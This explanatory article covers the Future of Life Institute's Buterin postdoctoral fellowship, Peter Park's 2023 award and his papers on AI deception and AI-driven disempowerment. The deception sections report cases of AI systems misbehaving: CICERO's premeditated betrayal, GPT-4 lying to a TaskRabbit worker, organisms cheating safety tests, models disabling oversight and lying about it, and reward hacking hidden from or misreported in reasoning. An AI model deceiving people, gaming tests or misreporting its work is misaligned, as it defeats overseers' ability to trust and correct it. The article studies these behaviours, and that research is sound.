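# The Future of Life Institute's Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety: the 2023 Award

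## Who received the 2023 fellowship, and on what terms?

The Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety funds researchers with doctorates who want to work on existential risk from artificial intelligence, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or another permanent collapse in what humanity can achieve. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014, pays for it. In 2023 FLI gave one postdoctoral award, to Peter S. Park, a mathematician and cognitive scientist who held it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Park's adviser there, the physicist Max Tegmark, was also FLI's president.

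### FLI and the Buterin gift

FLI's stated mission is to steer powerful technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme, large-scale risks. It lobbies governments, runs publicity campaigns and makes grants. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, which more than 33,000 people signed, according to FLI's *2023 Annual Report* (2025).

Vitalik Buterin, a programmer and cryptocurrency pioneer, made the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a large gift of cryptocurrency in 2021. On its *Finances* page, FLI describes the gift as unconditional and part of it as an endowment. It also calls Buterin its largest donor "by far" and states that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. FLI gives no dollar figure for the gift there or in the annual report. In 2023, it took in about $625,000, spent $16.3 million, and covered the difference from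 its endowment.

Soon after the gift, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced a $25 million grants programme for reducing existential risk, and credited both Buterin and the community around Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency token. One part of the programme would fund research and education projects. The other, the Buterin Fellowships, was meant to bring more people into the field. FLI tentatively planned to include a fellowship that would pay computer science postdocs for three years at institutions of their choice.

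One year of the fellowship costs at most $90,000, less than 1% of the $9.9 million that FLI spent on grantmaking in 2023. That year, FLI recommended $1.86 million for one AI safety group, FAR AI.

FLI now runs the fellowships with the Beneficial AI Foundation. In its 2022 notices, FLI credited Buterin's money and named no partner, so the foundation may have joined after Park's round.

### What counts as AI existential safety research

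FLI will only fund work that meets its definition of AI existential safety, which is set out on its current programme page, *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*. The definition covers analytical and technical research. Analytical research examines how AI would most probably cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, and which kinds of research could lower the risk. Technical research qualifies if its success could help reduce the existential risk from highly impactful AI to extremely low levels.

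The fellowship covers, for example, work on giving AI systems objectives that do not reward them for deceiving their human overseers. Work on keeping self-driving cars from colliding is eligible only if the researcher has a coherent plan for generalising it to existential risk. FLI considers such work valuable but otherwise outside the fellowship's scope. FLI applies the same test to research that makes AI systems more competent in general.

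The call for the 2023 cohort used nearly the same two-part definition, so Park's application was very probably judged by it. The analytical half matters for Park because a researcher can meet it without building or repairing any AI system. When FLI published its next call, in autumn 2023, a reader asked in a comment whether people outside computer science and engineering could apply. Nobody replied, though by then FLI had chosen a mathematician who draws heavily on the social sciences.

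### The terms for the 2023 cohort

FLI opened applications in October 2022. *FLI September 2022 Newsletter* (Akhil, 2022) listed an $80,000 annual stipend, up to $10,000 for research expenses, and an application deadline of 2 January 2023. Chen and Jin, two fellows from the previous class, advertised the call on the Effective Altruism Forum and quoted further terms. Appointments would start in autumn 2023, fellows could spend the research money on things like travel and computing, and FLI would adjust the amounts to local conditions for universities outside the US, the UK and Canada.

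Neither notice gives the length of the award, but FLI's notices for the previous and following rounds both give three years. Jones (2022), introducing the first winners in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*, described the funding as "subject to annual renewals based on satisfactory progress reports", and mmfli's post *AI Existential Safety Fellowships* repeated that wording for the round that closed in January 2024. The 2023 cohort probably had the same terms, which would bring the stipend to $240,000 in total. The wording does not specify whether the $10,000 is a yearly sum or the total for the whole fellowship.

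Applicants also need someone at the host institution, typically a professor, to commit in writing to mentor and support their AI existential safety research if FLI makes the award, according to Harvard FAS's *Future of Life Institute*, an undated summary for Harvard researchers. This condition probably applied to Park's round, but the two short notices from October 2022 do not mention it.

### What FLI has changed since

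For the most recent round, which closed on 5 January 2026, the University at Albany's *The Vtalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety* lists $80,000 a year for up to three years, a $10,000 research fund and a required mentor. FLI offered the same stipend in 2022 and has not adjusted it for inflation.

A larger change is the pledge that anyone who accepts a Buterin fellowship must now make. Fellows must confirm that they know the Future of Life Institute (FLI) considers it a net negative for humanity when a fellow goes to work for certain AI companies, even on a safety team. These are companies that are racing to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across the board) and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. A fellow who goes to work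 for such a company within two years of finishing must give half of their gross pay each month, including bonuses and stock options, to a charity that the fellow and FLI agree on. FLI says the pledge is meant to keep the research community free from financial conflicts of interest.

FLI does not date the pledge. It is not in the October 2022 notices or the autumn 2023 post, which suggests that FLI added it later. The present wording, at least, cannot have been in the call that Park answered, because it mentions xAI, which Elon Musk did not announce until July 2023, six months after that call closed. Nothing in these notices indicates that the pledge binds Park.

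FLI also paused applications in the autumn of 2026, both for this fellowship and for its two PhD programmes. It explains on its *Fellowships* page that it wants to reflect on the programme and reassess its direction, but gives no timeline for a return. FLI does not mention money as a reason, and a shortage looks unlikely because it spent $46.2 million in 2025, nearly three times its 2023 total.

### The class of 2023

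FLI has named four postdoctoral fellows: Nisan Stiennon, at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, for 2022; Park for 2023; and Ekdeep Singh Lubana and Nandi Schoots for 2024. It lists no fellows after 2024.

The annual report's count of four new Buterin fellows for 2023 includes three PhD fellows, Yawen Duan, Caspar Oesterheld and Kayo Yin. The PhD fellowship is a separate award that covers five years of tuition and fees and includes a $40,000 stipend, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page.

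Park earned a bachelor's degree from Princeton in 2017 and a doctorate from Harvard in 2023, both in mathematics. *Dr. Peter S. Park*, the Future of Life Institute's profile for the award, gives his research topic as "human-AI dynamics". The profile starts from OpenAI's stated mission of building highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Park planned to study whether people who hand their decisions over to such systems will come to regret a choice they may be unable to reverse. He would use experiments on current AI systems, evidence from evolution and history, and mathematical models of an AI-led future.

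That question is very broad for a three-year award. Most of it concerns how people and institutions respond to AI, so it fits the analytical half of FLI's definition better than the technical half.

The Conversation's *Peter S. Park*, an author profile, lists Park as a postdoctoral associate in Tegmark's lab at MIT from "2023–present" and as director of StakeOut.AI, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI. The profile is undated, so it is unclear when "present" was. Three full years from autumn 2023 would have ended in autumn 2026. Neither FLI nor The Conversation gives an end date for the fellowship or a later post for Park.

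### Tegmark's two roles

FLI openly lists Tegmark as Park's adviser. Tegmark also signed FLI's annual report for 2023 as its president, and still held that title in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Max Tegmark* (2025), a profile for a Singapore conference on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page now lists Tegmark as founder and chair, and Anthony Aguirre as president and chief executive. So for at least part of the fellowship, Park's supervisor was also the head of the organisation that funded it. If the mentor rule applied in Park's round, Tegmark was presumably also the professor who promised in writing to support the application.

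This does not necessarily mean that anyone acted improperly. FLI pays the postdoc's stipend, and nothing suggests that Tegmark gained money from the award. But a funded researcher is very useful to any laboratory, so outsiders have reason to ask who selected the recipient.

FLI received almost 100 applications across the PhD and postdoctoral fellowships in the first round, and Jones reported that an external panel of 25 academics picked the nine winners. There is no comparable account for 2023. FLI's annual report names the four winners but doesn't identify the judges or give the number of applicants. *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute* includes a researcher's account of helping to review applications for the PhD fellowship, which suggests that FLI used outside reviewers in more than one way. If an outside panel also chose Park, which FLI could easily confirm or deny, most of the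 worry goes away.

The Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) lists the situations in which conflicts most often arise, including decisions about transactions with an organisation that employs an FLI director, officer or staff member. A payment to MIT for a postdoc in the president's lab seems to fit, though the policy does not mention fellowships. A director with a potential conflict must disclose it, may give the board relevant information, and must then leave the meeting before the final discussion and vote. The remaining directors must decide whether the arrangement is fair, in FLI's interest and the most advantageous FLI could reasonably get.

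The rules also cover insiders' close relatives and the organisations that employ those relatives. This could matter because Tegmark's wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, also sits on the five-member board.

The board adopted this policy on 24 February 2024, more than a year after applications for Park's round had closed. The document does not refer to an earlier version, so it cannot show which rules, if any, governed the 2023 decision. Through the pledge, FLI now asks its fellows to guard against financial ties they might form with AI companies after they leave, but its published terms contain no rule about fellows who work under FLI's own officers.

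### Papers from 2023 to 2025

Most of Park's papers from these years concern large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. GPT-4 is an example. The computer science bibliography *Peter S. Park* has entries for eight separate works in the period:

- 2023: *Artificial intelligence in psychology research*, a preprint.
- 2023: *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, a preprint about a real forecasting tournament.
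- 2023: *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, a preprint about people who lose their livelihoods and bargaining power to AI.
- 2024: *AI deception*, a survey of examples, risks and possible remedies, in the journal *Patterns*.
- 2024: *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, a preprint that compares pooled forecasts from language models with those of a human crowd.
- 2024: *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*, in *IEEE Access*.
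- 2024: *AI-Augmented Predictions*, a preprint about language models as assistants to human forecasters, which an ACM journal published in March 2025.
- May 2025: *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, a preprint.

The bibliography doesn't record funding, so it doesn't show which of these papers the fellowship supported. The three 2023 entries give only a year, and fellowship appointments began that autumn, so Park may have finished some of this work before receiving FLI's money.

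Four years after the first award, the "Results" section of FLI's postdoctoral page still reads "No results to show yet". The corresponding section of the PhD page has a long list, including eleven papers from the lab of one former fellow, Zhijing Jin. Most likely, nobody has filled in the postdoctoral page, since Park's papers were not hard to find. *The Guardian* covered the findings on deception, and MIT News relayed the story, including Park's warning that the dangers will grow as AI systems get better at deceiving people.

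## Have AI systems learned to deceive people?

In August 2023 Park and four co-authors released *AI Deception*, a survey of cases in which AI systems had misled people. The paper covers game-playing programs as well as language models, and concludes that a range of systems had learned to deceive people. Park and Simon Goldstein, of the Australian Catholic University, were joint lead authors. Aidan O'Gara, Michael Chen and Dan Hendrycks came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. The journal *Patterns* published the paper on 10 May 2024. The preprint's acknowledgements list MIT's physics department and the Beneficial AI Foundation as Park's funders, and do not mention FLI.

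Park originally wanted to challenge Meta's claim that it had built an honest AI player for the board game *Diplomacy*, and the authors widened the project into a survey largely at Hendrycks's suggestion. They still examined Meta's player most closely, reading its game records themselves, whereas for most other cases they relied on published experiments and news reports. All the systems date from 2023 or earlier, so they are poor evidence of how current models behave.

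### A definition without intentions

Park and colleagues define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in others to achieve something other than truth. They look at behaviour, asking whether a system regularly leaves people with false beliefs and whether the pattern makes sense as a result of optimising for something else, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. The traditional definition, on which a liar says something they believe is false and intends the listener to believe it, would require settling whether an AI system has beliefs and intentions, which researchers dispute.

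An OpenAI experiment with a simulated robot hand fits this definition well. Human reviewers watched the hand from a fixed camera angle and rewarded it when it seemed to have grasped a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball without touching it, which looked like a grasp. The reviewers' approval reinforced this behavior. The system learned to fool the reviewers without needing to know that they existed.

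It is harder to say whether imitation counts as deception. Language models learn from human text and often repeat its mistakes, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis. In 2023, GPT-4 correctly answered fewer than 60% of the multiple-choice questions on a benchmark of such misconceptions. The natural objection is that these are errors rather than deception. A student who repeats a mistake from a textbook has not deceived anyone, and a chatbot that agrees with a mistaken user may be making the same mistake.

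The authors expected this objection and reply that an honest inquirer aims at accuracy, while a language model is trained to predict how a text will continue, so its false answers follow from its objective and are not accidents. They add that the harm is similar either way, and that disputes over definitions will be little comfort if AI systems spread false beliefs across society.

In an appendix, they argue that current systems may well have beliefs and goals. They rely on functionalism, the view that something is a belief because of the role it plays, not the material it is made of. On one version, a system has beliefs and desires if we need them to explain what it does. A stricter version also requires the right kind of internal representations, and they leave open whether AI systems have those. They then argue that AI systems can deceive even on sceptical views. If a language model only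 plays roles, it can still learn to play deceptive ones. If it is a "stochastic parrot" that predicts words without understanding them, researchers can still separate the predictions that leave people with true beliefs from those that leave them with false ones.

The appendix makes a good case that researchers can study deception without first settling what an AI system believes. Its case for counting imitation as deception is weaker. The body of the paper describes the false belief as a *means* to some other outcome. The robot hand fits this description, since it got its reward because reviewers believed something false. But a model can predict text well even if nobody believes the story about knuckles, so there the false belief is only a side effect. Dropping the "means" requirement would make imitation count as deception, but almost any systematic mistake would then count too, because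 developers do not train language models on truth alone.

### CICERO's promises

*Diplomacy* is a game of world conquest in which players make and break alliances. Meta's *Diplomacy* program, CICERO, negotiated with people in ordinary language and beat human experts. To make it honest, Meta trained it on a "truthful" subset of its data and trained it to send messages that matched its planned moves. Meta's researchers described the result as "largely honest and helpful". One of them, Mike Lewis, wrote in 2022 that CICERO was designed never to "intentionally backstab", because all its messages corresponded to actions it planned at the time.

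Park and colleagues found a game in Meta's own records that is hard to reconcile with this. CICERO was playing France, and people were playing England and Germany. CICERO first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to help England if any country moved into those waters. Once England trusted this promise, CICERO told Germany that everything was ready for the attack.

The order of the messages matters because Lewis's defence allows for an honest promise that is later broken when plans change. Here the plan to attack came before the promise. The authors call this premeditated deception, which is the most natural reading of the transcript. A record of the moves CICERO was planning when it wrote to England would be better evidence than the chat alone.

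Their other examples are weaker evidence against Lewis's explanation. As France, CICERO agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England instead. As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human player asked why, CICERO answered that it had expected Russia to betray it. The authors hold that an honest commitment must be sincere when made and must then be kept. CICERO clearly broke these commitments, but they could still have matched its plans when it made them, which is all that Lewis's explanation required.

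CICERO also claimed to have a girlfriend. After its servers went down for ten minutes during a game, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with her. The authors suggest that the lie may have helped by making CICERO seem human, and in the appendix they attribute it to the goal of winning by building trust. I don't see much support for that attribution in a single message.

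Meta trained CICERO on messages from human players, and a person might well type an excuse like this, so imitation explains it at least as well.

Park and colleagues partly agree with the obvious defence of CICERO, that *Diplomacy* rewards betrayal and all its players know it. They write that deception is "not so surprising" in a system whose training selects for it. But they object that Meta chose this game and then advertised CICERO as honest. They would have preferred a collaborative game, and suggest that an ethics board might have asked for one. They also accuse Meta of persuading the journal *Science* to publish a falsehood.

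That accusation goes a little too far. One premeditated lie refutes "never", but "largely honest" is a claim about how often CICERO lied, and the authors give no rate. Their evidence is still useful because it shows that a large company tried to train an honest system, announced that it had succeeded, and missed clear counterexamples in its own data.

### Feints, dead organisms and a burglar

AlphaStar, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, played the video game *StarCraft II*, in which players see only part of the map. It learned to distract opponents by sending troops to an area without following up with an attack, and it beat 99.8% of active human players. These feints are deception in the same sense as a footballer's dummy, since the rules allow them and opponents expect them. They show that training an AI to win can produce misleading behaviour that nobody programmed.

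In an experiment with simulated evolution, researchers tried to stop digital organisms from multiplying too fast by measuring each variant's replication rate in a test environment and removing the fast ones. The organisms evolved to "play dead," reproducing slowly during the test and quickly the rest of the time. Park and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's engines, which cut their emissions only during inspections. Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, the organisms didn't know what they were doing. Selection kept the variants that passed the test. This makes safety tests less reassuring, since a system can defeat one without planning to.

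The best-known case of a language model deceiving someone comes from a test of GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit testing the model for OpenAI, gave it the task of hiring a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. A worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment. A human evaluator had given GPT-4 hints several times when it got stuck, but according to the survey, nobody suggested lying, and GPT-4 came up with the excuse itself. This was one conversation, in a test designed to look for this kind of ability.

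Thilo Hagendorff gave language models a scenario in which a burglar wanted the more expensive of two items, only the model knew which room held it, and the model wanted to prevent the theft. When the burglar asked where the expensive item was, GPT-4 pointed to the room with the cheaper item 98.33% of the time. Less advanced models did so less reliably.

The task measures whether a model can work out which answer would create a useful false belief. GPT-4 could do this, and the weaker models' lower scores fit the authors' view that the ability grows with scale. The 98% result should not be read as a rate of lying, because the prompt supplies the motive and most people would think it fine to mislead a burglar.

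The authors list more than a dozen deceptive AI systems, but they chose these systems for being deceptive and describe no systematic search. The examples can prove that deception happens and show how many forms it takes, but not how often it happens, because nobody counted the conversations and games in which the systems were honest.

### Flattery and false explanations

Sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Ethan Perez and colleagues tested it in 2022 by giving language models a short biography of a user and then asking a political question. The biography did not state the user's view on the question. The models tended to give the opinion one would expect from someone with that background. For example, a Democrat was more likely to get an answer in favour of gun control. Larger models did this more. Additional reinforcement learning, in which developers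 reward a model for preferred answers, did not increase sycophancy.

The experiment shows that the models adapted their answers to their audience. It is less clear that they deceived anyone, because gun control has no agreed correct answer and the user might not end up with a false belief. In a companion result, models gave less accurate answers to factual questions when the user profile described someone as "very uneducated", which fits the definition better.

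Park and colleagues draw on work by Miles Turpin and colleagues to describe unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's explanation does not reflect what produced its answer. Turpin's team gave GPT-3.5 a story about a Black man and a White woman and asked which of them was trying to buy drugs. In one version, the man asked about prices and the woman fidgeted with her pockets. In the other, the man fidgeted and the woman asked about prices. GPT-3.5 chose the man both times. It cited his questions about prices in the first version and his fidgeting in the second, and never mentioned race.

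The test is well designed because changing one thing at a time reveals a cause that the explanation leaves out. The paper compares such explanations to human self-deception, but acknowledges that self-deception is hard to distinguish from ordinary error. Whether or not the analogy holds, anyone who checked GPT-3.5's decision by reading its reasons would have missed the prejudice.

### Risks and remedies

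Park and colleagues sort the dangers into three groups:

- **Malicious use:** people could use deceptive AI for fraud, election tampering or recruiting terrorists.
- **Structural effects:** sycophantic and imitative systems could entrench false beliefs, deepen political divisions and lull people into handing over decisions. Businesses that take strategic advice from systems like CICERO could become more deceptive.
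- **Loss of control:** AI systems could cheat their safety tests, or use deception to gain power over people.

Fraud is the most immediate of these, but the evidence for it does not quite match the paper's subject, learned deception. The paper begins by distinguishing learned deception from deepfakes, which people make on purpose. Yet its examples of fraud are mostly cloned voices, deepfake extortion and phishing emails, where the intent to deceive comes from the criminal. Park later studied phishing and persuasion experimentally.

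The argument about control is more speculative. Like Park's fellowship plan, it starts from OpenAI's stated mission. The authors argue that if AI systems came to control most resources, those systems could use methods that rich people and companies have long used, such as selective lobbying and misleading research. The people in charge could become figureheads. None of the 2023 cases comes close to this, and only one step in the argument, the cheating of tests, has some evidence behind it.

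The authors propose four remedies. They want regulators to treat AI systems capable of deception as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk" by default, using the categories in the EU's AI Act. Developers of high-risk systems would have to assess risks, keep logs and allow human oversight, and could not deploy a system until reliable tests had shown it to be trustworthy. "Bot-or-not" laws would require companies to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, and to label AI-made images and videos, perhaps with a thick red border. The last two remedies are research on detecting deception and research on making systems less deceptive.

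The broad definition causes problems here. If repeating common misconceptions counts as deception, every major language model of 2023 was capable of it, and the default rule would have classed them all as high-risk or banned them. The authors may accept that, but it is a much larger proposal than regulating systems that scheme. The deployment rule also depends on reliable tests, and the authors fear that AI systems will learn to cheat on them.

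To detect deception, they describe checking a model's answers for consistency and using "AI lie detectors" that compare its output with its internal representation of what is true. They acknowledge that both methods have limits. A good liar can be consistent, and training a model to pass consistency checks might make it a better liar. Lie detectors were still at an early stage, and would not catch a myth that the model itself represents as true.

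The paper distinguishes truthfulness, which means that a model's statements are true, from honesty, which means that they match the model's internal picture of the world. Developers can measure truthfulness more easily, but improving it may give a model a more accurate picture of the world, including of the people it might deceive. The paper therefore recommends separate work on honesty.

### What later research adds

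Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, a much larger survey from November 2025, also define deception without requiring intent, but add that the deceiver must stand to gain. In their formal version, a system sends a signal *Y*, and the receiver forms a belief *X* and takes an action *A*. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

1. *A* benefits the system, or could do so.
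2. *A* is a reasonable response to *X*.
3. *X* does not match what the system itself believes.

A model that repeats the knuckle myth would probably not qualify as deceptive, because it gains nothing from what the reader does next. This improves on the 2023 definition. The third condition is awkward, though, because it depends on what the system believes, and a behavioural definition is meant to avoid that question. The paper also claims that systems with enough capability and incentive will "inevitably" deceive when circumstances trigger it, which a review of existing experiments cannot establish.

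Policy researchers have focused on AI systems cheating on tests. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) list deception among eight categories of risk for which developers should set limits in advance. One of their three case studies is "evaluation deception", which they class as a cross-cutting risk. If a model can mislead its evaluators, they can't trust its results on weapons or hacking either.

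By February 2026 there was laboratory evidence of deception by general-purpose models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes models told to achieve a goal "at all costs", some of which disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it when confronted. Leading models also regularly recognised that they were being tested. The report, like Park, defines deception by behaviour, and its examples from "recent" models include the story of CICERO's girlfriend, which dates from 2022. Overall, it judged that models did not consistently show such abilities in deployment, and that in the laboratory they usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

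In October 2026 Google published a kind of measurement that the 2023 survey lacked, on reward hacking, where a model scores well by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. In one small training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

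Google also had a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was not part of any production model, so the percentages do not apply to Gemini 4 Argon.

Models have also learned to describe work they never did, which is more serious than leaving out a shortcut. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a study of openly available models, reports this in training runs with a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. The models cheated on the tasks, but their written reasoning described really solving them.

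## Why might people threatened by AI fail to act together?

Park's fellowship plan was mostly about how people would respond to AI. In October 2023, he and his adviser, Max Tegmark, released *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, a paper on one part of that question: why people whose jobs are safe for now do so little to help those who are already losing work. They use a mathematical model of conflict to argue that a divided movement lets its opponent defeat the threatened groups one at a time. As in the deception preprint, the acknowledgements credit MIT's physics department and not FLI.

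In the paper, "AI-driven disempowerment" means that people first lose their livelihoods to AI, and then the economic and political bargaining power that came with having work. The main example is digital artists. In 2022, AI image generators were promising but flawed. Some artists wanted to resist at once, while others thought the threat was overblown and waited. A year later the images were good enough to take many artists' income, and the artists who had waited had lost time they could have spent organising. The paper argues that workers in other professions are now making the same mistake about the threat to artists.

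### A war of many battles

Park and Tegmark model a conflict between a pro-human movement, which wants to restrict AI to uses that help people do their jobs, and an AI replacement movement, which wants to deploy it without such limits. The pro-human movement has *m* parts, such as separate professions, and the AI replacement movement has *n*. They fight a series of battles over issues such as laws, contracts and copyright. The pro-human movement wins once it is *n* battles ahead and loses once it is *m* battles behind. Mathematicians call this a gambler's ruin, after a gambler who keeps betting until they or their opponent runs out of money.

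Each movement divides its strength equally among its parts. If the AI replacement movement is *s* times as strong overall, then one of its parts is ρ = *sm*/*n* times as strong as one pro-human part. The pro-human movement wins any single battle with probability 1/(1 + ρ). It wins the whole conflict with probability

q = (1 − ρᵐ) / (1 − ρᵐ⁺ⁿ)

unless ρ is exactly 1, in which case q is *m*/(*m* + *n*).

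A movement that splits into more parts can lose more battles before it is defeated, but each part is weaker and loses more often. The table shows how these two effects combine against an opponent with ten parts.

| Parts in the pro-human movement | Chance of winning if the opponent is equally strong (*s* = 1) | Chance of winning if the opponent is four times as strong (*s* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.600 |
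| 2 | 0.960 | 0.387 |
| 3 | 0.973 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.974 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.001 |

A movement in four parts does better than a united one against an equal opponent, but when the opponent is four times as strong, a united movement wins 60% of the time and one in five parts almost never does. With ten opposing parts, full unity becomes the best choice once *s* passes about 2.5. Park and Tegmark prove more generally that if *s* is large enough, complete unity is best, and the chance of winning falls steadily towards zero as the movement splits further. This still holds when they change how much luck matters in each battle or give the defending side an advantage.

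The united movement's 60% chance against an opponent with four times its strength depends on that opponent being split into ten pieces, each weaker than the movement. If the opponent unites too, the chance drops to 20%.

Park and Tegmark advise encouraging whistleblowers at AI companies as a way to divide and conquer the other side. But in their equation, splitting a united opponent in two lowers the pro-human movement's chance from 20% to 14%, because the opponent keeps all its strength and can now lose a battle without being defeated. Splitting the opponent helps only if it breaks into at least five parts. Whistleblowers could still help by weakening the opponent.

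### Who joins and who refuses

The second half of the model is about whether members will agree to unite. Going from *m*₀ parts to a smaller number, *m*₁, requires everyone's consent, and each member then pays a one-off cost *c*. If the movement wins, each member receives a benefit *b* in every later period. Members discount the future at a rate *r*, so this stream of benefits is worth *b*/(eʳ − 1) to them today. A member refuses when

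(b/c) × (q(m₁) − q(m₀)) / (eʳ − 1) < 1

which just means that the expected gain from unity is smaller than the cost.

Take the movement that faces an opponent four times as strong, and could raise its chance from 0.39 to 0.60 by merging its two parts. If *r* is 0.1, a benefit in the next period counts for about 90% of the same benefit now, and members will join as long as *b* is more than about 0.49 times *c*. If *r* is 1, the next period counts for only 37%, and *b* has to be more than about 8.05 times *c*. Park and Tegmark call this heavy discounting myopia. (One sentence in their account of it has members refusing when *r* is "sufficiently low". It should say high, as the equation and the rest of the passage make clear.)

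Naive members underestimate *b*, their gain in each period, compared with *c*, the one-time cost. Someone with an *r* of 0.1 whose *b* equals *c* ought to join, but will refuse if they think *b* is only 0.4 of *c*. Collaborationists think *b* is negative, meaning they expect to be better off if the AI replacement movement wins, so they would refuse even if *c* were zero.

Defeatism and complacency are mistakes about *s*. A defeatist who believes the opponent is 20 times as strong, when it is really four times as strong, will think that unity raises the chance of winning by about 0.05 percentage points. With an *r* of 0.1, they would join only if *b* were more than 200 times *c*. Park and Tegmark explain that a complacent member, who thinks the opponent is weak, expects to win either way and so sees no reason to join. By the table's figures, someone who believes that *s* is 1 has a further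 reason not to join, because they will think that merging two parts into one *lowers* the chance of winning, from 0.96 to 0.90.

Campaigners therefore have to be careful that their efforts to overcome complacency don't make people defeatist. The paper's advice is to persuade future victims both that the threat is serious and that resistance can work.

### What the model leaves out

Most people can stay out of a campaign and still benefit if it succeeds, so even a patient and well-informed person may leave the work to others. Economists call this free riding, and it is a very common reason for inaction. Nobody can free ride in the merger that Park and Tegmark describe, because it requires unanimous consent and one refusal stops it for everyone. Members also give something up only if everybody agrees, whereas an actor who goes on strike loses wages without knowing who else will hold out. Free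 riding may well explain more of the public's inaction than the five weaknesses do.

Treating the parts as equal is also a problem, because a small group with a lot of leverage may matter more than the number of parts. The Writers Guild of America won protections against AI in 2023 after a 146-day strike, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA later won its own deal. Park and Tegmark credit the writers' decision to act early and think their win helped the actors. This supports the advice not to wait, and the two unions did help each other. But both could stop film production, which a freelance illustrator cannot do, and they won without a broad movement of future victims.

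Each side's strength is also hard to estimate. The number *s* combines money, people, public support and morale. AI companies have most of the money, while opinion polls tend to favour stricter rules, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other. The case for complete unity depends on *s* being high. The paper reasonably defends this assumption by pointing to the industry's resources and the steady improvement of AI, but it does not measure *s*.

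Finally, the model has only two camps, and some parties are hard to place. The paper argues that film studios misjudged their interests in 2023 by fighting their writers and actors, because companies selling AI video could eventually replace the studios too. The same studio could therefore be an ally against AI video companies and an opponent in the next wage negotiation. The paper also says the same division includes the dispute between people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about its future harms. But a researcher who campaigns against biased software may not be losing work to AI, and may disagree with Park about the facts rather than underestimate a shared threat.

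### Quotations and old campaigns

The paper cites statements by AI leaders and cases from history as evidence. It groups the statements by the weakness they might encourage. Under naivety, it cites Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who wrote that people would remain the "apex species". Under collaborationism, it cites the AI researcher Rich Sutton, who said that we should not resist succession by AI. Under complacency, it cites Andrew Ng, who in 2016 compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

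Park and Tegmark acknowledge that these statements do not prove an intent to divide anyone, and say only that they justify further investigation. A more basic problem is that the list's categories are so broad that it is hard to think of a statement about AI's risks that would count against the model. Playing down the danger counts as encouraging complacency, and playing it up counts as encouraging defeatism. Sam Altman's remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world is listed under defeatism, though it could just as easily have alarmed people into action. The paper also has no data on whether these remarks changed what any listener did.

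The corporate histories are better evidence that companies sometimes divide their critics. Packaging companies and their associates, including Coca-Cola, created Keep America Beautiful, which ran famous advertisements with the line "People start pollution. People can stop it." According to the paper, the campaign shifted blame for waste from companies to individuals, and split environmentalists into those who wanted to clean up litter now and those who wanted less packaging. In this case, the paper does say that the campaign was designed to serve corporate interests. Plastics companies later promoted recycling through the Council for Solid Waste Solutions, although scientists had warned executives in 1973 that sorting plastic was "infeasible".

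The military cases are less useful. In 1941 about 36,000 British troops routed 150,000 Italians, whose positions in North Africa were too far apart to support one another. In the First Balkan War, the Ottoman Empire lost after splitting its armies into groups. But it was a single state and lost to a league of four, so the outcome depended on whether the armies could fight together, not on how many governments ran them. Park and Tegmark picked all these examples because they fit the model. They did not look for conflicts that the more divided side won, which a test of the model would require.

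### How many jobs has AI taken?

Waiting is a mistake only if the threat is real for the people who are waiting. By late 2026 some people had certainly lost their jobs to AI, but the numbers were small. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, *Fortune*). US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026 alone (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

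Goldman also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. Subtracting the layoff count from this figure doesn't show that AI has created jobs overall, because the count leaves out hiring freezes and posts that companies quietly leave empty, and the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished. In June, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries.

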